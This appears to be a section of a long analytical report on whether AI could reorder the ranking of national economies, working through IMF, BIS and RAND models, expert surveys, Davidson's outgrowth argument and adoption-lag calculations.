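In industries that sell mainly at home, such as health care, education and construction, the United States scores 0.67 for exposure and 0.77 for preparedness, and China scores 0.43 and 0.64. Multiplying each country's two scores gives China a productivity gain 53% as large as America's. Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy, which calculates how investment, trade, interest rates and exchange rates respond. They run a high case, in which AI raises American productivity by 4.3% over ten years, and a low case, in which the gain is 1.5%.

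| Region | GDP gain after ten years, high case | Low case | How far the United States pulls ahead, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% | – |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
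| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The last column, calculated from the first, shows that the ratios change little. China's economy currently grows about 2.2 points a year faster than America's, so it would make up the 1.8% it lost relative to America because of AI in about ten months. If export controls or other barriers to AI access halved the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging markets other than China, their GDP would gain about one percentage point less. America's gain would then be more than three times that of low-income countries, but the ratio between the sizes of their economies would still change by less than 4%.

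China scores poorly because so many of its people work in factories, and the exposure measure counts jobs. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that robots and other machines may benefit from AI by more than the number of exposed jobs suggests. If so, their model understates China's gain. The model also allows no foreign ownership, so it leaves out any profits American companies would earn from AI used abroad, which would raise American GNI more than GDP.

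Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a BIS working paper, looked for such differences in actual growth data from 56 economies and 16 industries. They ranked industries by exposure to AI, with finance, education and information at the top and agriculture, transport and construction at the bottom. Between 2022 and 2023, the more exposed industries outgrew the others by a larger margin in countries better prepared for AI. For a one-standard-deviation increase in preparedness, growth rose about two percentage points more in a highly exposed industry than in one with low exposure.

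To get national figures, they gave every country the same increase in preparedness and averaged the predicted effects across its industries. Cambodia had the smallest effect. Compared with Cambodia, the extra growth was on average 0.6 percentage points higher in advanced economies and 0.4 points higher in emerging economies. The gap of 0.2 points a year between the two groups would change their relative size by about 2% in a decade. Luxembourg and Hong Kong had the largest gains because of their large financial sectors. Norway's gain was small because so much of its output comes from mining.

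The BIS result is close to the IMF's, but it provides little independent support. Both papers use the IMF's preparedness index and base their exposure measures on the same earlier research. The BIS data also cover only one year, when few companies relied on AI. In April 2023, only a third of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their companies regularly used generative AI in any part of the business. AI is unlikely to have added two percentage points to an industry's growth that soon. Finance and information may have grown quickly in countries with good digital infrastructure for other reasons, such as the recovery from the pandemic.

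Rich countries might also gain more because their workers are expensive. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?*, model what happens when robots become more productive. The model has one advanced and one developing country, each producing with labour, ordinary capital and robots (Alonso, Kothari and Rehman, 2020, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations*). Firms in the advanced country already use more robots because wages there are higher, so better robots raise its output more. Investment becomes more profitable there, so capital leaves the developing country, whose GDP falls for a time.

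In the IMF's simulations every region gains from AI, whereas here one country's gain can make another poorer. In an extended model, Alonso and colleagues assume that robots replace only unskilled workers. Export prices then fall relative to import prices in the country with more unskilled workers, and its GDP may never recover. The Council puts the long-run American gain in this research at 4.7% to 19.5%; the higher figure applies if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers. If the United States gained 19.5% and a developing country gained nothing, their size ratio would change by 19.5%, slightly more than in the 45% example above. This is a long-run effect with no specified date.

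### Exchange rates could hide the gain

Cerutti and colleagues find that the dollar would weaken if the United States gained more from AI than other countries. The usual expectation is that it would strengthen, because of the Balassa–Samuelson effect. When a country gets better at making exports, its exporters pay higher wages, and employers in the rest of the economy have to match them. A haircut then costs more even though barbers are no faster, so the country becomes expensive relative to others.

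AI may reverse this effect because it raises productivity so much in services sold domestically, such as health care and education. Those services become cheaper relative to other goods. Wages rise throughout the economy, including in export industries where productivity has improved less, so the currency has to weaken to keep exports competitive. In the IMF's simulations, the dollar falls modestly, and it falls most against the currencies of emerging and low-income countries.

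In rankings at market exchange rates, a weaker dollar would offset some of America's extra growth. America's whole advantage over China in the high case is 1.8%, so a fall of about 2% in the dollar against the yuan would cancel it. Comparisons at purchasing power parity would still show the full gain.

### Which rankings could change

The IMF, BIS and Alonso studies all forecast that AI will favour rich countries. The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates, so on these forecasts AI would reinforce its lead and slow emerging economies' catch-up. At PPP, China has the largest economy, and AI would slightly reduce its lead.

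Even at the highest estimate, AI alone would not make China's economy larger than America's at market exchange rates. On the IMF's April 2026 figures, China's GDP was 64% of America's. If AI raised China's GDP by 45% and America's by half as much, that share would rise to 76%, or to 93% if the United States gained nothing. China could still overtake the United States because of its other sources of growth.

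Gains of a few per cent can reorder only countries that are already almost level, as India, Britain and Japan are in the IMF's forecasts for 2027. In the high case, advanced economies such as Japan gain 1.7% on emerging Asia over ten years, enough to put Japan back ahead of India if nothing else changed. But India is forecast to grow 6.3 percentage points faster than Japan in 2026, and at that pace it would recover the loss in about three months.

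### What experts expect

Formal models leave out much that economists know, so surveys are a useful check. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical medium-run forecasts from government agencies and private firms.

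The survey also included a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as human workers are now. In this scenario, autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists still expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, and the expert groups combined expected about 4%. Growth rates like these occurred in the decades after the Second World War.

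If the United States grew at 4% for twenty years while an economy of the same size that gained nothing from AI grew at 2.5%, the US economy would end up 34% larger. If the other economy got half of the extra growth, the difference would be 16%.

Experts expect surprisingly little growth from AI this capable, given how easily the models in the previous section produce much more. Yet the average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. The dramatic advances of 2026 may therefore have changed fewer growth forecasts than one might expect.

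Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening but consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They are replying to people such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has suggested 10% to 15%. If one country grew at 5% a year for 15 years and another at 2%, the first economy would grow by 54% relative to the second, enough to catch up if it started at 65% of the second's size. At 15% against 2%, its relative size would more than triple in ten years.

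Such gaps would open only if some countries missed the boom, and many economists expect the gains to spread. In a *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, published in October 2026, 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to get significant growth and productivity gains from AI over the next decade (冷眸, *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*, 2026). Some worried that developing economies with weak infrastructure would fall further behind. In an earlier *Financial Times* survey of 183 people in China, Europe and the United States, only 21% thought America's productivity lead would shrink (Semafor, *Economists expect AI to boost US productivity*, 2026). These results are compatible, since most countries can gain from AI while the leader gains at least as much. Neither survey, as reported, gives growth rates by country, so they don't show how large the gap would be.

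A slump in AI investment might also hit many countries at once, and so change rankings little. Hashim (2026) reports in *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* that speakers at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok in October 2026 called the AI boom a key driver of global growth and warned of the risks if investment faltered. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said any slowdown in the industry "would be felt across the world", according to The Express Tribune's version of the same story.

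### An economy with autonomous agents and one without

None of these forecasts covers a country that bans the most capable AI while its rivals adopt it. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, comes closest. It simulates an advanced economy, based mainly on American data, from 2025 to 2045 under two policies. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers and researchers completely, and the economy can add more of these systems by buying computing power.

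People and agents are perfect substitutes in Agent World, and each agent does the work of one to ten people. The number of agents depends on how much the economy spends on computing and how much computing each agent needs. Because nobody knows these values, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations. Growth averaged 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was 2.6 points, and Tool World ended up larger in about 2% of the runs.

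If two economies start at equal size and one grows 3.8 percentage points faster each year, it will be about 2.1 times as large as the other after twenty years. Sytsma's average ratio is higher, at 3.6, because a few runs with enormous growth pull it up. With the median growth rates, the ratio is about 1.65. A country at 60% of a rival's size could therefore catch up in twenty years if it allowed agents and the rival did not.

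That would be a reordering, but a slower one than China's overtaking of Japan, when the growth gap was about 9 points. In most runs, Agent World starts to pull away within 10 to 15 years. Growth accelerates sharply once agents make up at least 90% of researchers, and in those runs the gap reaches 25 points or more by 2045. Letting agents do only part of the research brings much smaller gains.

The simulation gives close to an upper bound on the growth gap between countries, because its two economies do not trade, copy each other's discoveries or change their policies for twenty years. A real government that saw a rival growing almost three times as fast would probably reconsider its ban. Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without disruption, so Agent World might do worse in practice.

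### Why most of these methods cannot describe full automation

The multiplication that Acemoglu and Aghion use limits how large the estimated gain can be. If AI could do all work, automating everything were worthwhile, and it saved the entire cost of labour, the formula would give a one-off productivity gain of 57%, equal to labour's share of costs. In the models of the previous section, AI that could do all work would let the economy multiply its own workforce, and growth would stay high for as long as that continued. The formula values each task at its present share of costs, which works well for small changes, but full automation would greatly change those shares.

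The IMF's comparison would also lose its meaning if AI could do every job. Every country would have the maximum exposure score of one, so America's advantage in exposure would disappear. Differences in access to chips, energy and robots would probably matter far more than they do in the model. The BIS study relies on growth in 2023, when full automation was still far off.

The central calculation also changes, because it treats AI's effect as a one-off rise in the level of GDP. If the follower's one-off gain is half the leader's, the ratio of their sizes can at most double, however productive AI becomes, but if the follower's growth rate is half the leader's, the ratio can rise without limit. A leader growing at 30% a year and a follower growing at 15% would change their relative size by a factor of 3.4 in ten years, compared with 18% under the highest ordinary forecast.

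## Could a small lead grow until one country outproduces the rest of the world?

When growth is superexponential, a country's growth rate rises as its economy expands, so the larger of two economies grows faster and its lead widens, even if both use AI equally well. Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth, makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world combined, but only if it made a determined effort to stop others from copying its technology.

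### Why the larger economy would pull ahead

If two countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative size never changes. Under hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the growth rate rises in proportion to output. Davidson uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is the number of years and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the growth rate is *k* × *Y*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table follows two economies of size 2 and 1, with *k* = 0.02.

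| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4% | 1 | 2% | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6.7% | 1.25 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 20% | 1.7 | 3.3% | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 100% | 1.9 | 3.8% | 26 |

Like the earlier run with automated research, the equation eventually gives infinite output, here in year 25.

Both economies follow the same path, with the smaller one 25 years behind. That lag stays constant, but the leader grows more and more in 25 years. In Davidson's example, which uses a smaller lead, a country whose economy is 50% larger than a rival's is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output came to double every two years, a 14-year lead would equal seven doublings, or a factor of 128, and the leader would produce more than 99% of the two countries' combined output. However, the leader would have to keep up that pace for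 14 years to open the full gap.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the same mechanism with a different equation. The follower's output at time *t* is e^(*t*²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times as large as the follower at *t* = 1 and 150 times as large at *t* = 2. How fast the gap grows depends on the length of a unit. If it is ten years, the leader begins a decade ahead and takes another decade to become 20 times as large, by which time it is growing at 40% a year.

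These examples are dramatic mainly because they assume that growth responds strongly to size. With the standard parameter values used earlier for automated research, the growth rate rises only with the fourth root of output, so an economy twice as large grows just 19% faster. Its lead still widens, but much more slowly than in Davidson's illustration. If the smaller economy again starts at 2% a year, the size ratio rises from 2 to 2.2 after 24 years, instead of to 26. If it starts at 10%, the ratio reaches 2.6 after ten years and 4.6 after twenty.

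Hyperbolic growth alone never changes the ranking, because the larger economy always grows faster. But it makes small differences in how well countries use AI matter much more. Suppose the smaller economy in the table started growing at 5% a year and the larger one at 4%. The smaller economy would take 69 years to catch up at constant rates, but only 17 if each rate rose in proportion to output.

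A smaller country might gain such an advantage by investing more. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that authoritarian countries could expand their industry faster because they can hold down consumption or ignore environmental rules. In one of their examples, automated factories can double in number every two years, and a country uses 75% of them to build more factories. By the same arithmetic, a country that used 90% would outgrow one that used 60% by a factor of 2.4 in ten years, so its automated industry could start at 42% of its rival's size and catch up in that time.

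### Trading blocs and the 50% threshold

If a country trades or shares ideas with others, its growth depends on their output as well as its own. Countries that trade with each other therefore grow more like a single large economy. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. If the United States had 25% of world output and grew in isolation, the countries with the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

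Davidson doubts that the United States could bargain its way past half of world output. If it refused to trade, its share would shrink towards zero, so it could hardly demand terms that raised its share. He thinks its lead in AI might take it past half, based on the comparison with Britain described earlier. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is 1:3, and he multiplies it by eight to match Britain's rise between 1500 and 1900. The result is 8:3, which gives the United States about 70% of world output. The same calculation would raise China's share from about 20% to two-thirds, as its ratio went from 1:4 to 8:4.

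Britain's record gives little reason to expect this. An eightfold rise over four centuries needs a growth gap of only half a percentage point a year, whereas the same rise in ten years needs 21 points. The smaller rise in Maddison's figures for 1700 to 1870 would take the United States only to 52%, barely past the threshold. (At PPP, which those figures use, the American share is smaller than a quarter to begin with.)

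A group of allies might produce more than half of world output without any boost from AI. Davidson's approximate shares are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. They add up to 50.5%, so losing any one member would put the bloc below half.

A bloc with just over half of world output would also have little advantage at first. If it started with 51% and was growing at 3% a year, and both sides followed Davidson's equation, it would be only 16 months ahead of the other 49%. It would not reach three-quarters of world output until it was growing at almost 150% a year.

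### Doing without foreign suppliers

No country makes everything an advanced economy needs. Chips are the clearest case, since making them takes many specialised steps in different countries. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, has learned.

Davidson replies that a leader might accept this loss. If a sudden halt to trade cut every country's output by two thirds, a country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half and be on course to outgrow the others. Because it could credibly threaten to stop trading, it might negotiate a deal that spared everyone the loss and preserved its lead. It could also reduce trade gradually, so that its output never fell but the rest of the world grew more slowly. Davidson adds that if economies doubled every year, or even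 every week, a leader would soon make up any loss.

But a leader would have to accept the loss before it was growing that fast. At 30% a year, an economy that fell to a third of its size would take about four years to recover. In Davidson's equation, the fall would also slow growth by returning the larger economy in the table from its size in year 20 to its size in year 10. A real country would keep its knowledge and rebuild faster than that. The assumption that every country loses equally matters more, because a leader that relied on foreign chip machinery could lose more than the countries that make it and fall back below half of world output.

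### Copying the leader's technology

The objection Davidson finds hardest to answer is that followers can copy what leaders had to discover, as Japan and China did. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph of performance against computing time that made similar systems easier for others to build. Customers can also train their own models on the output of an AI they rent, and take apart any chip or robot they buy.

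A government that wanted to preserve its country's lead would have to restrain its own companies. When an American company sells advanced technology to a foreign one, both profit, and neither loses anything when the sale helps the buyer's country catch up. The US government would have to ban many such sales, making Americans poorer for a time to raise their future share of world output. Davidson thinks this would conflict with American values and require far more coordination than the country has today. He can imagine it happening if a small group seized power with the help of obedient AI, or if the United States and its allies extended today's chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

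Even without copying, much of the growth would happen abroad. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and AI would be most valuable when combined with them. Davidson expects American AI systems to tell workers in countries such as Germany how to build robots in existing factories. Those robots would build more robots, mostly in the same places. Their output would count towards German GDP, even if American companies took much of the profit. A country could therefore dominate AI and still produce only a modest share of the world's goods.

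### Breakaway groups

If 51 of 100 equally rich people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People might foresee this and refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson suggests they might join anyway because they accept the risk, as people do when they join a coup, or because AI might let them make binding promises never to split. He finds it more plausible that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, or that the bloc could be a single country whose government can stop part of it from breaking away.

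The group most likely to start with more than half of world output is a coalition of allies, and a government's ability to hold its own country together doesn't help hold a coalition together.

### Is a lead of months enough?

One commenter on the essay objected that Davidson overestimated how easily rivals could copy new products. People take months or years to work out how something was made. If AI let one country make progress at 100 times the normal speed, its rivals' engineers would still work at human speed, and anything they copied would already be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems in a data centre, rather than thousands of employees, would hold the important secrets. On this view, even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

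Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too. If AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should speed up copying by at least as much, since a copier starts with more clues. The commenter replied that this holds only if the followers' AI is nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson conceded that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast.

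*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers a simple way to express this disagreement. It models a leading and a following country in AI, in which copying closes a fixed fraction *δ* of the capability gap each month. If the leader's own research adds *d* to the gap each month, the gap settles at *d*/*δ*. Making research 100 times faster on both sides makes the gap 100 times as large if copying stays at its old speed, but leaves it unchanged if copying speeds up equally. The model also distinguishes the calendar lag, or how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from how long the leader could stop and still remain ahead. A country six months behind may need much more or much less than six months to catch up.

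Davidson's other reply was that the intelligence explosion would eventually slow down, and followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. They could still catch up if building robots and factories took many more years. The commenter expected the leader to have built most of the world's useful physical capital by then.

The dispute therefore depends largely on how fast physical capital can double. A country that starts with a quarter of the world's capital has to triple it to match everyone else's, assuming theirs doesn't grow. To do that in six months, it must double its capital every 3.8 months. A country that starts with 1% would have to double its capital every 27 days to catch up in the same time.

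MacAskill and Moorhouse give some reason to think robots could multiply this fast. A $100,000 robot that did the work of five people earning $50,000 each would pay for itself in under six months, even after running costs. In principle, the owner could then buy another. But competition would lower the price of robots' work as they became plentiful, and the factories that make them take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse say power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, and their fastest example, Tesla's factory in Shanghai, took ten months. On present evidence, a six-month lead is too short for a country to outbuild the rest of the world, unless AI first makes construction several times faster.

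Existing companies could slow a leader further. Davidson pointed out that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the follower instead. The commenter thought a leader with superhuman AI could get around ASML by buying it, hiring its staff or going to its suppliers. Davidson expected even that to delay the leader by many months, which could be its entire lead.

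### A single company

Davidson thinks one company outgrowing the world is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Because AI in a data centre cannot mine copper or assemble cars, the company would also need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up.

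Davidson puts world output at about $100 trillion a year and the world's physical capital at four times that, or $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of capital nine months before its monopoly ended, and that capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion (2⁹ = 512), more than everyone else's combined. Davidson thought capital probably wouldn't double that fast soon after AGI. He expected a doubling time of about a year, at which $1 trillion would become only $1.7 trillion in nine months.

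He later revised the argument in the company's favour, deciding that it should start from the end of the software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much better than AGI and could design robots that multiply faster. He still bet against the company in the discussion of the essay. A government would also have an obvious reason to intervene, since a company with that much industry could soon build an army.

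A company's one real advantage over a country is that its managers can refuse any sale that helps a competitor. Companies within a country compete with each other, so the country gradually loses its lead unless the government prevents it.

### Resources in space

A country could also outgrow the world by claiming resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson suggests that capturing all of the Sun's energy could raise output a billionfold, if raw materials did not run short first.

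Claiming new resources would raise the leader's share of world output only if it could take more than its existing share of them. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if others realised what was at stake and resisted. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, the same country might end up with more than 90%. Davidson leaves open which is more likely.

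Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. A country that reached 90% of world output through better technology would lose its advantage once technology approached its limits and the others caught up. But if it had meanwhile claimed 90% of the solar system's energy and materials, the others would remain smaller even after matching its technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and remains powerful largely because of that land. They argue that clear international rules on space would make other countries more likely to step in while they still could. Their argument is more about how long a lead would last than how quickly one could arise.

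### RAND's model of two competing blocs

Davidson considers copying the main uncertainty, but his equation has no term for it. Sytsma's RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), includes copying in its model. A decisive economic advantage (DEA) occurs when a leader's early advantage reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter. Sytsma models when this happens and when the gap closes by itself.

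The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- the technology gap, *x*, or how good each bloc's AI is;
- the deployment gap, *z*, or how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy;
- the hardware gap, *h*, or how many chips and data centres each bloc has to run AI on.

Together with ordinary capital, these determine *y*, the gap in income per person. All the gaps are in logarithms, so a gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 1 means the leader is 2.7 times ahead and 4.6 means it is 100 times ahead. After the initial advantage has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the yearly changes are

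change in *x* = λ₁ × *x* + β × *z*

change in *z* = ρ × *x* + λ₂ × *z*

change in *h* = μ × *y* + λ₃ × *h*.

A negative λ means a gap tends to close through copying and competition. At λ = −0.14, for example, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps the leader build still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. The other terms describe how one gap affects another. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it (β), better AI is easier to put to use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

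With plentiful hardware, the gaps close only if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ.

The second condition means that copying has to outweigh the loop in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use. In one of Sytsma's examples, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so either gap alone would halve in three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, and because λ₁λ₂ (0.04) is much smaller than βρ (0.81), the leader keeps pulling further ahead. A DEA therefore does not require an intelligence explosion.

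When hardware is scarce, a bloc can use and learn from only as much AI as its chips can run. This slows the leader, but it also creates a loop in which higher income buys more chips. In the version of the model where investment responds quickly, the gap widens if

β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ).

Slow investment delays these outcomes without preventing them.

### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The leader began with an unexplained advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table gives the results after 20 years for the runs with fast investment.

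| Length of initial advantage | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

With slow investment, 39% to 58% of runs reached a 100-fold gap, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. In the runs where the gap widened but stayed below 100-fold, the leader ended only about 30% ahead on average, so a DEA can be mild for decades.

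The high share of extreme outcomes comes mostly from the range chosen for λ₁. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. With the other ranges he used, any positive value guarantees that the gap widens. About 78% of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the other runs. Positive values accounted for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached it. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that AI leads reinforce themselves would expect a 100-fold gap in about a fifth of cases, instead of half.

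The upper limit of 0.50 is itself largely an assumption. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms, and assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast. He then assumed that half of the extra progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of it survives copying:

3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.5.

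Davidson and his critic disagree about precisely this figure of a quarter, and no evidence supports it over a much lower or higher one. The calculation also produces a difference between two growth rates, whereas the model multiplies λ₁ by the size of the gap. The two quantities are equal only when the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. Beyond that point, the leader's growth advantage in the model increases with its lead, which the calculation does not justify.

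Some of the initial advantages are also large. An average advantage lasting two years gives the leader about seven times the follower's income per person before the loops contribute. The three-month cases are a better test of whether a small lead can grow, because the same calculation puts the leader's income per person less than 30% above the follower's. A 100-fold gap is still common in those runs, but again mostly because of λ₁.

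Other assumptions also favor a runaway lead. In the main model, AI can replace people in every job, so the need for human workers never slows the leader. The two blocs do not trade goods, and the λs never change, so nothing stops a gap from widening once it opens. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap grew, a runaway lead would settle at a large but finite size.

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap after the leader had become five times as rich per person. In the harshest policy, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. This prevented the gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Acting earlier worked better, but the policy still succeeded in only about a quarter of the intelligence-explosion cases.

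The success rate is low partly because the policy is weak in the model. It lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, which has little effect when λ₁ is as high as 0.50. In the other cases, the model may overstate the follower's chances, because it assumes that a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income per person could impose such restrictions at no cost to itself.

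## Does slow adoption of AI narrow the gap between countries or widen it?

Slow adoption of AI narrows the gap between countries when it happens in the leading country and widens it when it happens in the others. Offices, factories and hospitals usually need years to make good use of an invention. While the leader's companies are still working out how to use AI, its growth stays modest and other countries have time to respond. The adoption lag, which is the number of years one country trails another in using a technology productively, widens the gap because the leader grows faster during those years.

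Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated how long each of 25 technologies took to reach 139 countries. The earliest tenth of countries had personal computers within about 11 years of their invention, while the latest tenth took 17 years or more. The first 11 years postponed the gains for almost every country, and the further delay of at least six or so years in the latest countries gave the early adopters a lead.

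### What a lag is worth

Suppose two economies are identical except that one does everything *D* years later. The follower's GDP today is then what the leader's was *D* years ago, so

leader's GDP / follower's GDP = leader's GDP today / leader's GDP *D* years ago.

The leader is larger than the follower by however much it grows during the lag. A ten-year lag makes the leader 22% larger at 2% annual growth, and about five times as large at 18%. If output doubled every year, even a three-month lag, about how far some AI developers trail others, would make the leader 19% larger.

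The ratio widens only while growth accelerates. A follower *D* years behind grows at the rate the leader had *D* years earlier, so the gap between their growth rates equals how much the leader has sped up since then. Once the leader has grown at a steady 18% for ten years, a follower ten years behind is also growing at 18% and stays at about a fifth of the leader's size. If the leader's growth slows, the follower catches up.

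A lag in adoption can also change the ranking if the smaller country adopts AI first. If AI adds *B* percentage points to annual growth, a country that adopts it *D* years before a rival gains *B* × *D* points on that rival. If AI added 16 points a year, an economy half its rival's size could gain the 69 points (in log terms) it needs to catch up by adopting AI a little over four years earlier. If AI added only 3 points a year, the smaller economy would need a head start of 23 years.

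### Why firms in poorer countries may automate later

The usual worry is that poor countries will adopt AI last. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay by Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries, estimates what such a lag would cost them. The technical note behind it, *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), starts from a task model like those described earlier:

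*Y* = (*K*/*f*)^*f* × (*A* × *L*/(1 − *f*))^(1−*f*),

where *Y* and *K* are again output and capital, *L* is the number of workers, *A* is how productive each worker is, and *f* is the share of tasks that machines do. Capital is spread over the machines' tasks and workers over the rest. As *f* rises, the shortage of workers matters less. Doubling the number of machines raises output by 87% when they do nine-tenths of the tasks, instead of the 26% calculated earlier for a third. Bottlenecks are milder here than in Jones and Tonetti's model, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Unlimited machines would make output unlimited even if people still did most of the tasks.

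A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a worker. Machine costs fall at a steady rate, so firms automate the easiest tasks first and the hardest last. If most tasks are of middling difficulty, the automated share follows an S-curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A poorer country follows the same curve *D* years later, where

*D* = *h* × log₂(*R*).

Here *h* is the number of years machine costs take to halve, and *R* is the cost of machines relative to labour in the poorer country divided by the same ratio in the richer one. If *R* is 10 and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is 3 × log₂ 10, or about ten years.

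Low wages are one reason machines are less attractive in poor countries. In the essay's example, a robot that does one person's job costs $50,000 a year to own and run. A worker costs $65,000 a year in Seattle and $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi, so the robot saves money in Seattle but loses $48,000 a year in Lilongwe. If the robot's cost halved every three years, a firm in Lilongwe would switch about 15 years after one in Seattle. But wages exaggerate the difference in what the work costs. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of what an American accountant earns but also handle fewer accounts, so the cost per account differs by much less.

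Machines also cost more to use in poor countries, where interest rates are higher, power cuts are common and engineers are scarce. The first wave of AI also has less to automate there. *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), Latham-Proença's follow-up, gives the example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where most people farm and the country is short of roads, trucks, medicines and houses. Excellent AI lawyers and consultants would do little to relieve those shortages. The formula for *D* leaves out this last reason because it assumes that both countries have the same mix of tasks.

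### A fast takeoff with a ten-year lag

In the central case, rich countries and China take 15 years to automate everything. Machines take over a tenth of the remaining human tasks in the first three years, half by the middle of year eight, and nine-tenths by year 12. Growth in these leading economies rises from 2% to 18%. Other developing countries have 5.4 billion people and an average income of $4,200. They would normally grow at 2.5% per person, and they get the same boost ten years later. The table shows the results of Latham-Proença's equations at five-year intervals.

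| Years from start | Growth in leading economies | Growth in developing countries | Income without the lag, relative to income with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 2.5% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 12.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 18.0% | 4.9% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 18.0% | 12.7% | 4.4 |
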